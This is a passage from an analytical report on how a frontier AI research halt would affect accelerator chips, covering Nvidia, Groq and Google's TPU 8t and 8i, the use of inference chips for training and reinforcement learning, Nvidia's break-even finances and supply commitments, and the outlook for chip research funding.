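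In August 2026, when the Groq racks entered full production, Nvidia reported the one outside measurement of their speed. The testing firm Artificial Analysis had measured 3,400 tokens per second with 100,000 tokens of input, four times as fast as the nearest competitor. StorageReview points out that Nvidia's result came from a private, prerelease system, while the competitors' came from public services with real customers. The test also used Gemma 4 31B, a model small enough to fit in about a quarter of one rack's memory. The result shows that the design is fast, but it doesn't show what a trillion-weight model would cost to run on it.

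### Google's two lines, and the other cloud companies

Google has gone furthest in separating training chips from inference chips. In 2026 it split its TPU into two chips for the first time, one for each job. Google Cloud's *8th generation TPUs* argues that the requirements of training and inference "have diverged sharply". The main differences are listed below. The group sizes come from StorageReview and the rest from Tom's Hardware.

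| | TPU 8t (training) | TPU 8i (inference) |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per second, 4-bit | 12.6 × 10^15 | 10.1 × 10^15 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 216 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth, bytes per second | 6.5 × 10^12 | 8.6 × 10^12 |
| SRAM | 128 MB | 384 MB |
| Chips in one tightly linked group | 9,600 | 1,152 |

The 8i inference chip and the 8t training chip are less different than their names suggest. The 8i has 80% of the 8t's calculating speed and 32% more memory bandwidth. To use the chip's full calculating speed, about 290 requests have to share each memory read on the 8i and about 480 on the 8t. By this measure, the 8i is close to Nvidia's general-purpose B200 and the 8t is close to Rubin.

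The 8t and 8i differ more in their networks. In the 8t's network, each chip connects to its neighbours in a three-dimensional grid, which suits the regular traffic of training. The 8i's network has more shortcuts. According to NAND Research, a message passes through at most seven links, whereas it could need 16 in a comparable grid. Google's *Our eighth generation TPUs* says the company chose this layout for reasoning models and sized the SRAM to hold their stored context.

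Google says the 8i gives 80% better inference performance per dollar than its last general-purpose TPU, Ironwood. A new general-purpose chip would also have beaten Ironwood, so this comparison doesn't isolate the gain from specialization. Google has since announced the 8i Max, which doubles the 8i's computing power and bandwidth, and the 8tx, for inference on confidential data. Google Cloud lists all four versions as coming soon, so a halt in the near future would mostly free older, general-purpose TPUs.

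Amazon moved in the opposite direction, from separate lines (Inferentia for inference and Trainium for training) to promoting newer generations of Trainium for both. Microsoft introduced its Maia 200 in January 2026 as an inference chip. Meta designed its first in-house chip, MTIA, to run recommender systems, and has relied mainly on Nvidia for training large models. Among the largest suppliers, Google offers separate training and inference chips, while Nvidia offers a general-purpose GPU with an optional inference accelerator.

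### Reinforcement learning uses both

The distinction is least clear in reinforcement learning, because generating the model's attempts at a task is mostly decode. Updating the weights afterwards takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as generating the attempts, since it needs both a forward and a backward pass. But decode uses the chip so inefficiently that generation can still take longer than the update.

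Suppose decode runs at 5% of a chip's peak speed and the adjustment runs at 30%. Generating a token takes 2 operations per weight, and adjusting for it takes 6. The ratio of decode time to adjustment time is then 2 ÷ 0.05 to 6 ÷ 0.30, or 40 to 20, so the chips are decoding for two thirds of the time. That share is higher if the developer discards some of the attempts.

An inference chip is therefore useful for a large part of modern training. Google Cloud advertises the 8i for both inference and reinforcement learning. When Microsoft introduced the Maia 200, it said its own model developers would use the chip for reinforcement learning and to generate synthetic data. A developer could run the model's attempts at tasks on inference chips and adjust the weights on a smaller number of training chips, copying the new weights to the inference chips after each round. This overlap would make it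 hard to tell from the hardware what a company is doing during a halt. After the halt, chips bought to serve customers could help train the next model.

### How well each kind of chip does the other's work

A cluster of Nvidia GPUs used for training can switch to serving customers with little loss. Inference providers buy the same chips, and one rack can hold a trillion-weight model. The main loss is the value of the fast network between racks, which training needs but ordinary requests barely use. Even a cluster that works poorly for training can work well for inference, as SpaceX found when it rented out its Memphis site.

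Google's training chip, the TPU 8t, would lose somewhat more performance when used for inference. When memory bandwidth limits speed, it should decode about three quarters as fast as Google's inference chip, the TPU 8i, and it can serve fewer users at once. But it should do prefill about 25% faster. Longer network delays would reduce its performance further, though nobody outside Google seems to have measured by how much.

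Chip orders would change little even if every chip freed by a research halt did only three quarters of the inference work of a new one. In the middle case for such a halt, this would raise first-year orders from 0.32 to 0.37 of the existing fleet. The real effect should be smaller, because most freed chips would be general-purpose and much of the work would be prefill.

The exception is very fast service. If Huang is right about the limits of Rubin GPUs, they could not give a customer 1,000 tokens per second from a large model, however many were spare. A provider that wanted to sell such speeds would have to order Groq chips or something like them, even if it had idle GPUs. It is unclear how many customers would pay for this. Huang's example prices for the fastest services were $45 and $150 per million tokens, compared with $3 to $6 for ordinary ones.

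Inference chips vary more in how well they can train:

| Chip | Large training runs | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GPUs in an inference cluster | Good, if the network between racks is fast enough | Good |
| TPU 8i | Possible, with at least 25% more chips than with the 8t | Good, especially for making the attempts |
| Rubin CPX, as Kuo describes it | Poor, because of its slow links | Useful for processing long inputs |
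| Groq 3 | Practically none | Useful for making the attempts, alongside GPUs |

The 25% figure for the TPU 8i reflects only its slower arithmetic. A large run would also have to span several groups of 1,152 chips, and the connections between groups are slower. Groq's chip, which Huang described as "designed just for inference", has a more basic problem. Its 500 MB of memory leaves almost no room for the intermediate results that the backward pass needs.

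If buyers followed Huang's advice and spent a long halt ordering hardware to serve customers, at least three quarters of each new data center would still be GPUs that could train a frontier model. The GPUs would need a fast network to train one as a single cluster. An owner that had saved money on the network during the halt would have to install a fast one before starting a large run, but could begin reinforcement learning on existing models much sooner.

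## Whether the remaining orders would fund chip research, and for which chips

Accelerators would keep improving during a long halt only if someone kept paying engineers to design them. Nvidia could do this with a small part of its current sales, although its contracts with suppliers make it less financially secure than it looks from its profits. Its smaller competitors have much less money to spare. Customers who only run models would also pay for somewhat different improvements from those that frontier training needs.

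### Nvidia's break-even point

In the quarter to October 25, 2026, NVIDIA had revenue of $115.8 billion and a gross margin of 74.8%, so it kept about 75 cents of each dollar after paying for the products it sold. Its operating expenses, which are research plus sales and administration, came to $9.2 billion. The revenue needed to cover them at that margin is:

break-even revenue = operating expenses ÷ gross margin = $9.2 billion ÷ 0.748 = $12.3 billion

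That is 11% of the quarter's sales, so Nvidia could lose almost 90% of its revenue and still pay all its engineers if its margin and costs stayed the same.

Most of Nvidia's operating expenses are research and development. In the quarter to July, these made up $7.05 billion of the $8.41 billion total (NVIDIA, 2026), up from $6.3 billion the quarter before. If research had the same share in the quarter to October, Nvidia now spends about $31 billion a year on it. This pays for software and computing as well as chip design.

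Nvidia's research spending has grown much more slowly than its sales. It rose from $8.7 billion in the year to January 2024 to $18.5 billion two years later, according to *NVIDIA Corporation — Consolidated Financial Statements*. Revenue rose 3.5-fold over the same period, so research fell from 14% of revenue to under 9%. Since research spending did not grow in proportion to sales, it need not shrink in proportion if sales fall.

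### What would use up the profits

When orders fall, a chipmaker's margins fall too, because it has to write off some of its unsold parts and cut prices on the rest. When sales of gaming chips collapsed in the summer of 2022, Nvidia's gross margin dropped from 65.5% to 43.5% in a single quarter, mainly because of about $1.3 billion in inventory charges. Even without a slump, Nvidia expects a lower margin of 71% to 72% next quarter and operating expenses of about $11.0 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Together, these changes would raise the break-even point to about 12% of expected sales.

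Nvidia's revenue over the past four quarters was $362 billion. The table applies the earlier estimates of chip spending in the first year of a research halt to that revenue. At October's rate, its operating expenses are $37 billion a year.

| Growth in remaining use | Nvidia's revenue in the first year | Gross profit at a 75% margin | Gross profit at a 50% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | $228 billion | $170 billion | $114 billion |
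| 1.7 | $134 billion | $100 billion | $67 billion |
| 1.5 | $69 billion | $51 billion | $34 billion |

In the middle case (1.7), Nvidia could cover its expenses even at the lower margin. If use grew only 1.5-fold and the margin fell to 50%, Nvidia would fall slightly short of covering them. If data-center orders stopped, Nvidia would still have its Edge Computing business, which sells chips for PCs, cars and robots and brought in $8.2 billion in the October quarter. At Nvidia's average margin, which is probably too high for this business, Edge Computing would cover about two thirds of the company's operating expenses.

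Supply commitments are a bigger threat than margins. Nvidia commits to buying memory, manufacturing capacity and other parts long before it sells the finished products. A year ago these commitments totaled $50.3 billion, according to NVIDIA. They reached $119 billion by April 2026, $279 billion by July and $390 billion by October. That is nearly eight times the total a year ago, while quarterly revenue doubled over the same period.

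Suppose Nvidia had to pay the $390 billion evenly over four years, or about $98 billion a year. In the middle case, it would need only about $34 billion of parts in the first year. Paying its suppliers would leave $36 billion of its $134 billion in revenue, which is slightly less than its operating expenses. The commitments could therefore use up almost all of the large cushion in the first calculation.

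That is close to a worst case for the first year, because suppliers would probably agree to postpone some deliveries, and Nvidia could sell the stored parts later. If use grew 1.7-fold again in the second year, Nvidia's revenue would recover to nearly $300 billion and the problem would largely disappear. Nvidia also had $57 billion in cash and bonds at the end of July.

Some of its other promises would become expensive at the same time. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, puts its total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion. The July filing describes two kinds that a halt could trigger:

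- Nvidia has guaranteed part of OpenAI's rent and power payments at a planned campus in Ohio, up to $105 billion. The guarantees start as each data center opens, beginning in the year to January 2029, so they would matter only in a long halt.
- Nvidia has promised to rent $36 billion of capacity from small cloud companies, typically for six years. These companies may take the capacity back whenever another customer offers more. A halt would make such offers rarer, and Nvidia would be left paying for more of it.

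Nvidia can use the rented capacity for its own research, which would at least make the second kind less of a waste.

### Whether it would keep spending

A company that can afford research may still cut it, but Nvidia did not in earlier slumps. The table compares full fiscal years, and Nvidia's end in late January.

| Year to January | Change in revenue | Change in research spending |
|---|---|---|
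| 2009 | −16% | +24% |
| 2020 | −7% | +19% |
| 2023 | Almost none | +39% |

The last slump was sharper than the annual figures show. Quarterly revenue fell 28% between April and October 2022, from $8.3 billion to $5.9 billion, while research spending rose from $1.6 billion to $1.9 billion. Research spending dipped about 4% in the spring of 2023, just as orders for AI chips began to surge.

The 2022–23 slump is weaker evidence than it looks, because it was mostly in gaming, and Nvidia was spending much of its research money on data-center chips that were still selling well. In a halt, sales would fall in the business the research is for. The financial crisis is a better comparison in that respect, because sales fell across the company. Nvidia lost money two years running but raised research spending in both. But it was much smaller then. Jensen Huang also ran the company through all three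 slumps, and another chief executive might choose differently.

Nvidia could also save money first by stopping its share repurchases, which would not require layoffs. In the October quarter, it returned $28.1 billion to shareholders through dividends and repurchases, three times its total operating expenses.

If Nvidia halved its current research spending, it would still spend about $15 billion a year, more than the $12.9 billion it spent in the year to January 2025, when Rubin was in development. Each generation is harder to design than the last, so the same money may buy less progress, but a cut of that size would not end chip development.

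Nvidia might find it harder to keep its engineers than to pay them. In the July quarter, $1.55 billion of its research expense was shares granted to employees. The latest shares had an average value of $184 when granted, so if a halt sent the price far below that, employees would in effect take a large pay cut. Some engineers would leave, though it is hard to say where they would go, since the halt would also hurt the rest of the industry.

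Research would probably grow more slowly with a halt than without one, even if Nvidia never cut it. Wheatley (2026), in *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*, reports that Nvidia expects revenue to grow 75% in the year to January 2028. That would take revenue from about $424 billion to about $740 billion. Nvidia is presumably hiring for a company of that size, but in the middle case its revenue would be less than a fifth of $740 billion.

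### Companies with less to spare

A much smaller fall in revenue would push AMD into a loss. In 2024 it had revenue of $25.8 billion and a gross margin of 49%, and it spent $6.5 billion on research and $2.8 billion on sales and administration. By the same calculation, it needed about 73% of its revenue to break even, compared with Nvidia's 11%. However, a halt would barely affect its sales of processors for PCs and ordinary servers.

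However, when AMD's revenue fell 39% between 2011 and 2015, it cut research spending by 35%, from $1.45 billion to $0.95 billion. During those years it concentrated the remaining money on Zen, a new processor design that rescued the company after 2017, and its graphics chips fell behind Nvidia's. If a halt left AMD short of money, it might again protect one product line and let another fall behind, most likely its accelerators.

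Broadcom is safer because it sells a lot besides AI chips. In its 2025 financial year, AI brought in about $20 billion of its $64 billion revenue, and business software brought in more than AI did. The AI share has grown since. Much of Broadcom's accelerator work is for particular customers such as Google, so that work depends on whether those customers still want a next generation of chips.

The hyperscalers could easily afford their own chip teams. The design of an advanced chip usually costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which is tiny next to capex of more than $700 billion a year. Whether the teams would still be worth having is less certain. A hyperscaler designs a chip mainly to avoid paying Nvidia's margin, so the number of chips it must use to recover the cost is:

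break-even volume = design cost ÷ saving per chip

If a design costs $500 million and saves $10,000 per chip, the company needs to install 50,000 chips to break even. In a slump, it would need fewer chips, and Nvidia would probably cut prices, which would reduce the saving. If the saving fell to $5,000 per chip, the company would need to install 100,000. Google uses so many TPUs that it would almost certainly keep designing them, but companies with newer or smaller programmes might give up.

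Startups that make inference chips could still sell them legally under a research halt, but they would have to compete with cheap second-hand GPUs. Most depend on investors or on a few large contracts. Cerebras, for example, agreed in January 2026 to supply OpenAI with up to 750 megawatts of computing. Good designs could survive even if the companies that made them failed, because richer companies could license them. NVIDIA has already licensed Groq's technology, and NVIDIA (2026) lists a payment of $2.9 billion to Groq in the July quarter.

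### Designs and factories

Designing a chip costs about the same whether the company sells one million or ten million of them. The cost of production lines rises with the number of chips they have to make, so companies build them only when they expect the orders. A slump in orders could therefore stop almost all construction of new production lines even if it didn't cut design budgets.

Revenue at the memory maker Micron halved in 2023, from $30.8 billion to $15.5 billion. The company kept research spending almost unchanged at $3.1 billion but cut capital expenditure by more than a third, from $12.1 billion to $7.7 billion.

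The cut in construction also delayed new technology. Micron postponed its next generation of memory manufacturing to 2025, because a company can't use a new process until it buys the machines to run it. Research and capacity are therefore more closely linked in memory than in chip design. Even so, the memory that accelerators use kept improving during the slump. SK Hynix lost several billion dollars in 2023 but developed HBM3E, a faster generation of high-bandwidth memory, that same year.

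Memory makers would enter a halt in better condition than they entered 2023. Memory prices are high, which is part of the reason Nvidia expects lower margins. Kerravala (2026) reports in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* that Nvidia's supply agreements run to the end of the decade. Those commitments would strain Nvidia during a halt, but they would support its suppliers and partly fund the suppliers' research with money Nvidia could not spend on its own. Nvidia has also announced a multiyear partnership with SK Hynix on future memory.

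TSMC is the least dependent of these companies on frontier AI. In 2024 it spent about $6 billion on research and $30 billion on capital expenditure, and about a third of its revenue came from smartphone chips. Phone makers would keep paying for smaller transistors, which accelerators could also use. Packaging that combines logic with memory is more at risk because accelerators are its main use. TSMC could keep improving this packaging with a small team, but it would have little reason to add production lines while existing ones were underused.

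A developer that resumed training after such a halt might therefore find that good new chips existed but took a long time to get, because a new leading-edge factory takes years to build, though packaging lines are quicker. The shortage would delay the largest fleets more than the first training runs, which could use chips already installed.

### Chips that would arrive anyway

A leading accelerator takes roughly three to four years from first plans to volume production, so the chips of the next two years already exist as designs. Nvidia's published plan has Vera Rubin Ultra in 2027 and a new generation, Feynman, in 2028. For a halt that began early in 2027, the position would be about as follows:

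| Expected date | Chips | State of the design when the halt begins |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Vera Rubin Ultra | Finished or nearly finished |
| 2028 | Feynman | Well advanced, with most of the main decisions made |
| 2029 to 2030 | The generation after Feynman | Early, and open to change |
| After 2030 | Later generations | Not begun, or only an outline |

Nvidia could delay releasing a finished chip if customers had too many old ones. In the July filing, it warned that customers may postpone buying new designs when they lack capital or data-center space. But Nvidia would also have a strong reason to release the chip. Chips freed from training would be cheap to rent, so customers would buy a new one only if it produced tokens at a much lower cost, and Nvidia could hardly win orders by selling more of its existing designs. A new generation could also spread quickly, since hyperscalers had Vera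 Rubin in use about a month after receiving it, half the time its predecessor took.

Research funding hardly matters in a halt of one or two years, because designers have already spent most of the money for the chips that would come out in that time. They designed those chips both for customers who train models and for customers who don't. A halt that lasts past 2029 would really test the fourth premise.

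### What inference buyers would pay for

Customers who run models want cheap tokens and, for some work, fast ones. The table gives a judgement of how much the improvements they would pay for would also cut the cost of training.

| Improvement | Value to inference buyers | Effect on the cost of later training |
|---|---|---|
| More arithmetic per dollar and per watt | High, especially for prefill | Large |
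| 4-bit arithmetic | High | Large if developers can train frontier models with it |
| Memory bandwidth | Very high | Large for reinforcement learning, modest for pretraining |
| Memory size | High | Moderate, since a model needs fewer chips to hold it |
| Fast links among dozens or hundreds of chips | High for the biggest models | Moderate to large |
| Fast memory on the chip itself | High for a few customers | Small, except in reinforcement learning |
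| Synchronised clusters of many thousands of chips | Low | Large |
| 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic | Low | Moderate, and falling |

Low precision was once the clearest difference between training and inference. Training adds up very small adjustments, which low-precision numbers can round to zero. Developers have worked around much of this problem. In 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model with 8-bit numbers for most of the arithmetic. In 2025 Nvidia researchers trained a model with 12 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens in a 4-bit format, and it scored almost as well as one trained in 8 bits. They had to keep some layers at higher precision, and a frontier model is far larger. If the method works at that scale, fast low-precision arithmetic, which inference buyers want most from the arithmetic units, will serve training nearly as well.

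Memory bandwidth helps less evenly. A developer's total gain from a chip depends on how much of the work each improvement speeds up:

new time ÷ old time = a ÷ s + (1 − a) ÷ t

Here *a* is the share of chip time spent generating attempts in reinforcement learning, *s* is the speed-up in that work, and *t* is the speed-up in everything else. Suppose new chips generate text three times as fast but do the rest of training only 1.5 times as fast. A developer that spends half its chip time on generation would finish training in 50% of the old time, and one that spends a fifth would need 60%. The more frontier training relies on reinforcement learning, the less it matters that inference buyers set the direction of chip research.

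Large clusters are the improvement most at risk, because inference providers have little use for them. Some of the work on their networks would continue because it has other benefits. For example, Nvidia's newest switches can use optical links built into the switch package, which save electricity, and any owner of a large data center would pay for that. But if frontier training runs were illegal, nobody would fund a test of such a network on one.

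### Two views of the direction

One view is that inference demand would sustain nearly all the relevant progress. Training and inference both consist mostly of multiplication, and both get cheaper with smaller transistors, better memory and lower power use. Companies other than frontier developers also train models, and they would continue to do so under a research halt. By the earlier estimate, their training could take up about 30% of the world's AI compute. These customers would still want chips that can run the backward pass, so designers would have little reason to remove that capability.

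Google's first TPU is the best historical support for the view that spending on inference chips can also fund the development of training chips. Google designed it to run finished models and put it into data centers in 2015. It worked with 8-bit whole numbers and could not train anything useful. Two years later Google announced a second version that could. The engineers kept the basic arrangement for multiplying numbers that the inference programme had paid for, and added floating-point arithmetic, high-bandwidth memory and fast links between chips.

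The opposing view is that designers have limited space on a chip and a limited number of engineers, so they may sacrifice the needs of smaller customers. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, launched in 2025, raised 4-bit speed by about half over the first Blackwell chips and added half as much memory again. Its 8-bit speed stayed about the same, and Nvidia cut its 64-bit arithmetic speed to a small fraction of what it had been. Scientists use 64-bit arithmetic for simulations, but they were a small part of the market. Frontier developers could be in the same position after a few years of buying no chips for training.

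Companies with a separate training chip could shift their research to inference fastest. Google could cancel the successor to its TPU 8t training chip and move the designers to its inference line without harming any product its remaining customers use. Nvidia would find it harder to drop training support from a general-purpose GPU, and would save less by doing so.

It is hard to measure how much training and inference customers each influence chip designs now. Blackwood (2026), in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*, notes that Nvidia does not report revenue from training and inference separately, although data centers account for 93% of its sales. Nvidia's product claims give a rough idea. When it introduced Rubin in January 2026, it claimed five times Blackwell's 4-bit speed for inference and 3.5 times for training. The claimed improvement for training is smaller but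 still large for one generation.

### How much training would lose

The table shows what would happen to training if it received only part of the usual 30% yearly gain in computing capacity per dollar.

| Yearly gain for training | After three years | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.2 times | 3.7 times |
| 20% | 1.7 times | 2.5 times |
| 10% | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |

The top row is the most likely for the first three years, because designers had settled most of the details before the halt. After that, a gain near 20% seems reasonable if orders recover as in the middle case. The 10% row would require a deeper slump, or a market that moved mostly to chips like Groq's. Under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, the restrictions on chip research could push the gain close to zero regardless of customer demand.

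Price cuts could matter as much as any of this. At its current margin of about 80% on a B200, Nvidia could halve the price and still profit on each chip. That would double the computing a buyer gets per dollar, as much as two and a half years of ordinary progress. Unlike better designs, the discount would probably disappear once frontier developers started bidding for chips again.

A developer resuming after five years would most likely find chips two to four times as good for the money and networking that had improved much less. The largest pretraining runs would have to wait for someone to build and debug a cluster of a size nobody had used for years. Google took about two years to go from an inference chip to its first training chip, and engineers starting from general-purpose GPUs should need less time.
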